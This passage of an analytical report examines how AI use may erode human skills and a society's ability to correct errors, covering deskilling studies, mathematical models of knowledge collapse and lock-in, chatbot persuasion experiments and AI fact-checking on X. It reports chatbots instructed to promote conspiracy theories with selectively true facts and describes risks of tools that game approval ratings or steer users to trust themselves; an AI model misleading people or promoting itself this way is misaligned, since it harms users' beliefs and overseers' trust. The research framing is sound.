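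A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. AI users still skipped slightly more problems, but chance could easily explain that difference. So the better experiment gives evidence of a modest loss in performance and weaker evidence that people give up sooner.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, though, so those who asked for answers may differ in other ways from those who asked for hints.

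The AI users may also have missed practice without losing any skill they already had. The people working alone had just solved a dozen similar problems, so they may have improved while the AI users stayed the same. This distinction matters little for a student, who ends up less able either way, but it matters a lot for an experienced editor, because missing a day's practice is very different from losing a skill built over twenty years.

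A study of doctors in Poland comes closer to the editor's situation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It included only the 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

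If AI caused the fall, these doctors lost part of a well-practised skill within months, and patients went home with growths that doctors would previously have found. But the researchers couldn't assign doctors to use AI or not, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. In the later period, even examinations that used AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it a few months before. Unless AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed too.

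Both studies concern tasks with a right answer, which makes a loss of skill visible. A reporter who gets worse at sensing that an account is one-sided has no measure like the adenoma count to show the decline. It is also unclear how closely skill at fractions or colonoscopy resembles skill at judging sources.

Some professions already protect skills that machines have made less necessary. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it worried that constant autopilot use would weaken their ability to take over. A journal could ask referees to write down their own view of a paper before using an AI assistant, and a newsroom could have junior reporters check some stories unaided. Changing the tool may also help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites a trial in which high-school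 students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

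## When erosion can be reversed and when it becomes permanent

If AI use has weakened reporters' ability to check stories, a newsroom can rebuild it by having them check stories unaided, as long as somebody there can still teach them. If nobody can, it has to hire a teacher from elsewhere. Whether a whole society can recover its ability to correct errors depends in much the same way on whether anyone can still teach the skills involved. Several mathematical models show why, although few of their numbers come from data.

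### How a loss of capacity becomes permanent

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. It tracks two quantities. Distortion, *D*, is the error that AI has added to a society's beliefs and that nobody has yet removed. Correction capacity, *C*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full strength). AI adds distortion at a steady rate *g*. People remove it faster when they have more capacity and when there is more distortion to find, and *c* measures how effective they are:

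*dD/dt* = *g* − *cCD*

Distortion wears capacity down at a rate set by *e*, for instance when referees who learned from slanted accounts stop questioning them. Capacity recovers at a rate set by *r*, as universities train historians and newspapers hire reporters:

*dC/dt* = *r*(1 − *C*) − *eDC*

The system is in a steady state when neither distortion nor capacity is changing. The equation for distortion then gives *CD* = *g*/*c*, and putting that into the equation for capacity gives *C* = 1 − *eg*/(*cr*). Capacity has to be above zero, so a steady state exists only if *g* is below *cr*/*e*.

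With *c* = 1, *r* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and time in years, the limit on *g* is 0.4. If AI adds distortion at a rate of 0.1, the society settles at *D* = 0.13 and *C* = 0.75. Tripling the rate to 0.3 lowers capacity to 0.25, so distortion becomes nine times as large, at 1.2. If *e* were zero, as the optimists in effect believe, capacity would stay at 1 and tripling *g* would only triple the distortion.

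When *g* is above the limit of 0.4, distortion grows indefinitely, but the society can still recover. If developers improve their models and *g* falls to 0.1, the society returns to *D* = 0.13 and *C* = 0.75, however high distortion had risen. Recovery may be slow. Bringing distortion down from 10 to 1 would take roughly 35 years, because a society with so little capacity left can't remove much more than 0.4 a year while AI keeps adding 0.1.

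This version assumes that capacity recovers by itself even when almost none is left. But universities need historians to train new historians, and young editors learn from older ones. Suppose instead that capacity can grow only from capacity that survives:

*dC/dt* = *rC*(1 − *C*) − *eDC*

A steady state with working correction now requires *g* = (*cr*/*e*) × *C*(1 − *C*). Since *C*(1 − *C*) is at most 1/4, the limit on *g* falls to *cr*/(4*e*), or 0.1. At *g* = 0.08, the society can settle at *D* = 0.11 and *C* = 0.72, but it also has a tipping point at *D* = 0.29 and *C* = 0.28. If a crisis pushes the society past that point, distortion keeps growing and capacity keeps shrinking, even though AI adds errors no faster than before.

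Repairing the AI may then come too late. Suppose distortion has reached 1 and capacity has fallen to 0.1 when developers remove every slant, so that *g* = 0. If capacity recovers by itself, the society eventually removes all the distortion. But if capacity can grow only from surviving capacity, the remaining correctors remove about two-fifths of the distortion before they disappear. The rest is permanent, an example of lock-in, in which a state persists after its original cause has gone.

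Help from outside changes the result. Suppose other countries supply a little capacity, which adds 0.02(1 − *C*) to the recovery each year.

| How capacity recovers | Highest *g* with a steady state | Highest *g* at which recovery is certain from any state | Tipping point at *g* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |
| Only from surviving capacity | 0.1 | None | *D* = 0.29, *C* = 0.28 |
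| From surviving capacity, with some outside help | 0.12 | 0.04 | *D* = 0.62, *C* = 0.13 |

With outside help, the society can lose much more capacity before it tips, and no loss is permanent as long as developers can bring *g* below 0.04. So recovery depends on how much capacity comes from outside compared with the distortion AI is still adding.

Archives, foreign experts and old textbooks could all help a society recover what it has lost. The Seattle newspapers of 1919 don't change when historians stop reading them, so a later generation could start studying them again. A country could also hire historians from abroad, unless foreign universities had come to rely on the same AI assistants and lost the same skills. Facts that survive on paper are therefore less likely to be lost permanently than practical skills that people learn mainly from one another.

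### How accurate AI could erode shared knowledge

In that model, the damage comes from AI's errors. But *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how AI could erode what a society knows even if its advice were accurate and unbiased. The paper's model separates general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, because symptoms mean little to someone who doesn't understand diseases.

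When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. She is rewarded for treating the patient well, but other doctors get most of the benefit from what she adds. If AI can give her the diagnosis, she has less reason to work through the case. Her patient may do better, but the profession learns less. If every doctor makes this sensible choice for long enough, general knowledge can shrink until the AI's advice is useless, because nobody understands enough to apply it.

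The model measures general knowledge by its precision, *X*, where higher precision means smaller errors. If people make a total effort *E* in one generation, the precision in the next generation, *X*′, follows from:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ*E*) + Σ²

Here λ is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. If Σ² = 1 and nobody makes any effort, precision falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4.

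Effort in turn depends on *X*, since a doctor who understands little about disease gains little from examining symptoms closely. A loss of general knowledge can therefore discourage the effort that would replace it. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how sharply people cut effort when its reward falls. Knowledge can collapse and stay at zero only if ε is above 4. At ε = 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

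The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to replace lost knowledge. When *X* is small, each generation loses precision roughly in proportion to *X*², and the effort needed to replace it shrinks at about the same rate. The reward for effort shrinks in proportion to √*X*, so the effort people make shrinks in proportion to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, this exponent is greater than 2, so effort falls faster than the amount needed and the remaining knowledge disappears.

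The threshold depends on how the model defines success. The √*X* comes from assuming that a prediction succeeds if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. If the reward instead shrank in proportion to *X*, the threshold would be 2. So even a good estimate of how people respond to AI wouldn't be enough to tell whether a profession was at risk.

If ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but that knowledge does not collapse in a society that starts with any. If ε is above 4 and AI is moderately accurate, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears, and general knowledge collapses in every society, however much it had at the start.

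### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if effort is elastic enough for a trap to exist, the best policy may have two phases. A regulator first suppresses AI's personal recommendations so that people learn for themselves and rebuild general knowledge. It then restores them but permanently limits their accuracy by adding random noise.

Even a complete moratorium on AI works only if it starts early enough. In this version of the model, the tipping point exists even without AI, though at a lower level of knowledge. If a society has fallen below that level, banning AI won't bring its knowledge back.

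The cap would also leave little margin for error. For a very large community, the best accuracy is ε/(1 + ε) times the accuracy that causes complete collapse, which is more than 80% of it because a trap requires ε above 4. A regulator that overestimated this critical accuracy by a third could set the cap above its true value and cause the collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that rivals would gain if it did. Regulators would therefore have to coordinate across countries and agree on how to measure accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think individual professions could adopt milder measures, such as mandatory warnings. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, other policies could reduce people's reliance on AI.

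Better sharing of what people learn would help without limiting anyone's AI. In the model, it always improves welfare and raises the AI accuracy at which collapse occurs. But the benefit grows slowly as a community gets larger. Expanding from a thousand people to a million raises that threshold by about as much as expanding from a million to a billion.

This model applies to the people who could correct the Seattle summaries. It doesn't describe the summaries directly, because nobody in it holds a slanted belief. A historian who reads the 1919 newspapers to answer one question also learns how to judge sources, and her published work helps others judge them. If an AI assistant answers her question, she may get the right answer without learning to judge sources or publishing work that helps others do it.

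### Objections to the collapse model

The model treats each generation as identical people who live for one period and respond to the same incentives. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies have several generations alive at once, including older experts who care more about passing on knowledge than about solving their next case quickly. She compares these experts to grandmothers, citing research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues on older women who use decades of experience to help their descendants survive.

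AI may give a young doctor less reason to study, but it doesn't have the same effect on a retired professor who reviews textbooks because she cares whether they are right. If enough people like her keep contributing, general knowledge never falls to zero. Robbins notes that the original paper supports this point. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady source of knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort, which makes total collapse impossible.

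Still, a society that avoids losing all its knowledge can end up with very little. In that extension, more accurate AI continues to lower the level of knowledge at which the society settles. The supply of older experts also depends on training younger ones. If young doctors stop learning today, there will be few experienced professors in 40 years, however many elderly people there are. Unless something keeps training their successors, Robbins's experts are left over from earlier training and can only delay the decline.

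Her proposal partly addresses this. She wants paid positions for senior practitioners to check AI output and use the failures they find to improve standards and training data. If those jobs were attractive enough, young people would have a reason to become experts. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer likewise wants public institutions that reward people for checking claims. He argues that markets currently pay much better for private predictions than for verification.

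The basic model also assumes AI produces no general knowledge of its own. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption, because AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added to what biologists know. AI could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that others learned more from each hour of her work. If these gains outweighed the knowledge lost because AI discouraged effort, the stock of knowledge would grow.

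Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case in another extension, where more accurate AI also pools people's knowledge better. If the pooling improves too slowly, shared knowledge still disappears as accuracy keeps rising. AlphaFold is weak evidence against this worry for subjects like labour history, because laboratories can check a predicted protein shape but not whether a historical account is balanced.

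### When AI learns from the beliefs it has shaped

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study the feedback loop between AI and the people whose writing trains it. They use the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning. Each person starts with one piece of information about an unknown quantity. She then repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around her. An AI system also averages people's beliefs, and everyone gives its answer some weight. If *a* is the AI's current answer and *m* is the average belief in its training data, its next answer is:

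*a*′ = ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m*

A low ρ means that the AI quickly adopts whatever people currently believe. A high ρ means that it mostly keeps its old answer.

People can reach a distorted consensus without AI if they listen mainly to their own group. If a majority has twice as many members as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority has about 76% of the influence on the final consensus but only 67% of the information. An AI system might reduce this imbalance by giving the minority's beliefs more weight. But if both groups rely on the system equally and more than 80% of its training weight goes to the majority, the system always makes the imbalance worse.

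A developer choosing these weights wouldn't know exactly how divided a society was or how much each group relied on AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* shows that if the AI updates slowly enough, the same range of weights improves learning in all the cases considered, but if it updates too quickly, essentially no such range exists. Even with fast updating, a particular choice of weights could still improve learning in many societies.

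This result doesn't rule out the optimists' hope that developers will repair faults within days. The problem in the model comes from retraining on users' current beliefs, not from updating in itself. A developer that quickly fixed a slant with evidence from the Seattle archives would be adding information that didn't come from its users.

In the model, specialised local systems that learn about each topic from the people who know it best also improve learning on every topic, while replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one. But this assumes developers know who is well informed. For the Seattle strike they might choose labour historians, but critics could reasonably object that labour historians have a slant too.

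This model can't show whether a society would recover from a distorted consensus, because nobody receives new evidence after the start. In the model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), people keep gathering evidence. Each person repeatedly makes noisy measurements of an unknown number and tells an AI her overall estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats that result as independent evidence, even though it partly reflects her own estimate, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then includes her inflated confidence in what it reports to everyone else.

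Whether this echo grows or dies away depends on:

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

In a model with *N* − 1 users and one AI, the AI gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the echo of users' earlier beliefs fades and they learn the truth. If it is above 1, they become more and more certain of a false value. At 1.1, for example, the echo grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 trips from users to the AI and back, and genuine evidence can't keep up because it accumulates at a constant rate.

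How easily this condition is met depends on how trust changes with group size. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each source tends to fall as a group gets larger. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. That is plausible for someone who knows nothing about the Seattle strike but less plausible for a historian who has read the newspapers.

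The equations also imply that people can recover if they come to trust the AI less. Suppose the product drops from 1.1 to 0.9 after those 100 round trips. The echo then shrinks by a tenth with each round trip and returns to its original size after about 90 more, while new evidence keeps accumulating. Each person's own measurements are accurate on average throughout, so anyone could discover the mistake by setting the AI's answers aside, but people who are almost certain of something have little reason to do so.

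### Simulated and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on controversial topics, such as whether population decline would benefit young people. In each round, another copy summarized all their opinions, and the simulated people treated the summary as expert advice. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

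Averaging opinions can't by itself produce a view so far from the starting average, so the language model's own biases or the way it wrote its summaries may have pushed opinions in one direction. The simulated people also received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how the loop could work but not how strongly it affects real people.

For real-world evidence, the team used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If feedback were reinforcing existing ideas, variety should have fallen over time, especially after OpenAI released versions trained on newer human data.

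The variety of these moral, political and religious concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the team could examine. When the team followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

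WildChat records what people typed rather than what they believed, so a user who asks about fewer political topics hasn't necessarily become less open-minded. People might also use a new version of the model differently because it has become better at some tasks, regardless of what data OpenAI trained it on. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why variety fell after the updates. Their evidence gives some reason to look for a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that one has locked in a false belief.

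### Which numbers researchers have measured

Nobody has estimated the elasticity of effort that determines whether knowledge can collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical". The other two models also lack real-world estimates of how much people's trust in AI amplifies their beliefs or how fast an AI would have to retrain to cause harm.

The closest evidence on effort comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI can solve their immediate problem. But programmers may have moved these discussions to private chats or company websites, or spent the time they saved on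 harder problems that taught others more.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing organisations that adopt AI assistants at different times and measuring how much their members publish or explain to others before and after adoption. They admit that this would capture only short-term changes in visible contributions. A collapse would depend on how people behaved over decades, which probably varies between professions. Doctors, for example, have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI answers their questions well.

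The collapse model predicts that in fields that have passed the tipping point, AI's recommendations should eventually get worse, because developers would have less new human knowledge to train on. If recommendations in heavily automated fields stayed good for long enough, that would count strongly against the model. But newer AI systems keep improving for other reasons, which could hide an early decline.

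The evidence is better on how quickly individuals lose skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models people's dependence on AI, reports that current data support its rates of skill loss but not its predictions of tipping points. But we can't tell from these rates whether people can regain the skills they lose.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population in which fully skilled people adopt AI only if it is better than their own work. Once everyone depends on AI, someone who stops using it has to work with little skill until she relearns. People may therefore keep using an AI system that is worse than they used to be, because they would lose too much at first by going back. How fast people relearn determines whether a population can get stuck this way, and how fast they lose skills affects how easily it happens.

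A temporary advantage could therefore have permanent effects. If an AI tool were briefly much better than newspaper editors, newsrooms might stop training editors and find it too costly to start again after the tool got worse. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds a similar trap, which is weaker when some people consistently work without AI. They keep their skills even as the average declines, so working unaided remains attractive to them, and others could learn from them later.

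These models most need evidence about relearning. The study of Polish doctors, for example, didn't measure whether a few months of unaided work would restore their earlier performance. Hospitals could find out by randomly assigning some experienced doctors to work without AI for six months and tracking their detection rates. *The enrichment paradox* predicts that recovery won't simply be the loss in reverse. If detection rates returned to their old level within weeks, permanent dependence would look unlikely in that job. If they recovered only partly, hospitals would need to protect the skill before more doctors lost it.

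## Whether AI can strengthen fact-finding faster than it weakens it

AI can also do some of the correcting. Repairing beliefs, the last step of the correction chain, is hard partly because people hold the same mistaken belief for different reasons. A newspaper correction can't answer all of those reasons, but a chatbot can respond to each person's own. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this on about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

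### Whether a correction undoes the damage

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

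| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the chatbots were allowed to lie, arguing for the truth did not make them consistently more persuasive. But a second conversation, in which a chatbot told misled participants what had happened and rebutted the false claims, more than reversed the effect of the first. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

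This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came minutes after the false claims, and the researchers had a record of each one. Correcting someone who read a slanted history a year ago would have neither advantage.

Prevention also worked. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about 60% and barely affected debunking. The chatbot didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Without the accuracy instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, but the contrast with Claude, Gemini and Grok shows that a capable model doesn't have to mislead people on request.

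The remaining rise of 4.6 points is the most relevant result for latent slant. When the chatbot argued for a theory under the accuracy instruction, an automated fact-checker rated only 5.9% of its claims as false. The chatbot could still mislead people by choosing true facts that pointed towards a false conclusion. An assistant with an accidental slant would not do this on purpose, but a fact-checker would find just as little to object to.

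The fourth experiment suggests that misled people may not mislead many others. After a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of participants who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and chance could explain the increases. People may fear looking foolish if they share a conspiracy theory, but they would have no such worry about repeating a sympathetic account of the Seattle strike.

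### Correcting rumours early

A chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even before investigators know much about an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second, suspected a conspiracy. Talking with a debunking chatbot lowered their belief by about 7 points more than talking with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts.

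Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and more on advising people to wait for evidence. That advice is sensible after a shooting, but it could equally make people doubt a conspiracy that turned out to be real.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church.

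Warnings can also reach people before a rumour does. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some read AI-written refutations of rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, and others read AI-written material on unrelated election topics. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims. The people who had read the refutations believed the rumours less, both immediately and after the election, when the researchers surveyed 4,385 of the participants again. They were also more sceptical of rumours that the refutations hadn't covered.

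Nine in ten participants received the material through a chatbot, and the rest read an article. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, so an election office might need only a good web page, which AI could draft quickly. The trial had no human-written warnings, so it can't show whether AI writes better ones than people do.

In all these experiments, researchers chose a doubtful claim before they tried to correct it. But nobody can refute a slant until someone notices it. AI could help more after that, because the developer may still have the conversations, and its assistant could show each affected reader what her account of the Seattle strike had left out. Without testing such corrections, it would be hard to know how readers would respond, and they could reasonably ask why they should trust the second account more than the first.

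### AI fact-checking in public

Ordinary chatbots already debunk known falsehoods reasonably well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than search engines did. AI summaries in search results did worse than ordinary links. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave false answers even after it had published corrections.

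X provides better evidence about large-scale fact-checking. Its users can ask Grok about a post or propose a Community Note beneath it. X displays a note only if enough volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, covering 29,294 posts. Only 3.3% of those posts had a displayed note, and 84% had no note, displayed or proposed.

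Grok can publicly confirm that a post is accurate, which the older Community Notes system can't do. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51% of posts "true". It also agrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agree with one another (58% against 59% in a study that Wack and Warren cite). But only 30% of its answers in Wack and Warren's own sample named a source or gave a link, which makes the rest harder to check.

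People also have to accept a fact-check's verdict. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Perplexity's fact-checks didn't divide them this way.

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write Community Notes, although volunteers still decide which notes X displays. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral volunteers rated the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning volunteers rated them only about 1 point higher. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones,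 probably in part because the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. The ratings measure how helpful people found a note, which can differ from how accurate it was.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes.

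Those figures also suggest that the number of displayed notes written by people has probably fallen by at least a tenth since AI joined. If people wrote 100 displayed notes a day before then, an 86% increase brings the total to 186. If X's writer produces 52% of these, everyone else, including other AI writers, produces about 89. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different months. Volunteers may also have had other reasons to leave.

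Some evidence suggests that the decline started earlier. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok launched on X to project participation in Community Notes had it not launched. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This fits the worry that AI replaces human checkers, though a projection from three months of data could miss other changes at X.

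Losing volunteers matters because they catch AI's mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes with factual errors, including one that called Trump a "private citizen". Volunteers had kept these notes from appearing. If more people leave, the remaining volunteers will have more AI notes to judge.

Volunteers can also block accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims of vote-rigging in a Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, and people and AI systems submitted notes on them, but no note got enough agreement to appear. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard found no displayed correction for 93.1% of the false claims it checked before the November midterms.

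DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, also found that AI needs people to establish the facts. Many government websites block bots, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an official has said. When a rumour is about something that has just happened, someone has to investigate it first. AI can then help the correction spread faster, but it can't replace the reporting lost when a newsroom closes.

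She adds that X runs the six AI accounts that write most of the AI notes. X's writer uses versions of Grok, the model family that also answers users' questions. If Grok tends to overlook a certain kind of claim, both the notes and the answers may miss it.

### The tools Forethought wants

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI will soon do much of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly. It would be harder to know whether a tool leads people towards the truth, and to get people to trust the tools that do.

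Forethought doesn't rank the tools it wants, but it discusses three kinds and recommends different preparations for each:

- **Forecasting tools.** These are the easiest to evaluate because events show whether a forecast was right. Forethought wants developers to train models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test them on later events whose outcomes they don't know.
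- **Tools that track misinformation.** Forethought thinks responsible groups should start early, while editorial judgement still gives them an advantage over groups that merely have more computing power.
- **Tools for conceptual research**, such as work on difficult philosophical questions. People can easily mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one, so Forethought wants research on training methods that don't depend on human approval.

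The first main risk it describes, "epistemic misalignment", is that a powerful tool could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers need some measure of quality to train a tool, and training can improve the score without improving the quality. X's AI writer, for example, learns from volunteers' ratings of which notes are helpful. Agreement between political opponents is probably a good sign that a note is accurate, but a writer trained to win that agreement could also learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes.

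The other main risk it describes is "trust lock-in", in which people come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it and keep using it. The tool might recommend itself over better rivals, perhaps because that profits its maker. The conspiracy experiments give this some support. In the first, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking with the promoting chatbot. But across all four experiments, people rated the debunking chatbots a little more favourably overall.

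Forethought's main remedy for trust lock-in is to make tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It suggests that organisations without the money to build tools could publish tests of tools built by others. X has released the code and prompts for its note writer, so outsiders can see the models' instructions. They would still have to test the models to find out which claims the models tend to miss.

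Forethought offers these ideas as a forecast and a plan, without data on how well they would work. Experience on X supports part of the forecast, because AI greatly increased the number of notes written, while the need for reliable facts and human agreement still limited what readers saw. Better tools could strengthen fact-finding considerably, but developing them faster won't by itself make reporters or volunteers work faster.

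### Keeping something to compare with

Several measures would keep people, models or records available for comparison, which could make it easier to notice a slant and trace its cause. None of them corrects beliefs directly, but the evidence they produce could give a developer or regulator a reason to act.

| Measure | Step it mainly restores | Who could run it | Main cost | Adoption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
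| Keeping some users on an older model | Tracing | Developers | Running two models and delaying improvements for some users | Twitter did this with its feed |
| Archiving old models | Tracing | Developers, libraries | Computing power to run them | Anthropic keeps its released models |
| Giving researchers independent access to data | Noticing and tracing | Companies, with regulators' oversight | Protecting users' privacy | X publishes Community Notes data |
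| Long-running panels that include non-users | Noticing | Universities, survey organisations | Paying participants for years | General-purpose panels exist |

When Twitter (now X) introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. This control group later let Huszár and colleagues measure the effect of ranking. They found that it boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

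A developer could do the same with an assistant and survey both groups about their beliefs. Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations requires 39,000 people per group, so a service with 900 million users would have to keep only about one in 23,000 on the older model. Like any A/B test, the comparison would miss a slant that both versions shared. The older model might also be worse, as GPT-4o was more prone to flattery than GPT-5 when GPT-5 arrived. Volunteers should therefore be able to leave, and developers should give both groups urgent safety fixes. No large AI developer appears to have announced a held-back group for studying beliefs.

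Archived models would let researchers put the same question about the Seattle strike to the 2026 and 2030 versions of an assistant. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires far more expensive hardware. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but keeping a model doesn't give outsiders the right to test it. Anyone can save a copy of a model that its developer publishes for download. An archive should also include each model's system prompt.

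Models trained only on text from before a certain date, which Forethought wants for testing forecasts, could also help here. If the cutoff were the end of 2021, the training data would contain very little AI-written text. Comparing such a model's account of a strike with a newer model's might show whether AI-written text had changed the usual account, though newer historical research could also explain a difference.

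Open data makes X easier to study than most assistants. Wack and Warren could download 3.1 million Community Notes and 235 million ratings, and Li and Bakker used the same kind of records. Grok's replies on X are also public, but 11.5% of the posts users had asked about were no longer available when Wack and Warren tried to collect them about six months later. Private conversations with assistants have no comparable public record, and current law gives researchers only limited access to them. Companies could let approved researchers analyse these conversations on company computers without taking copies.

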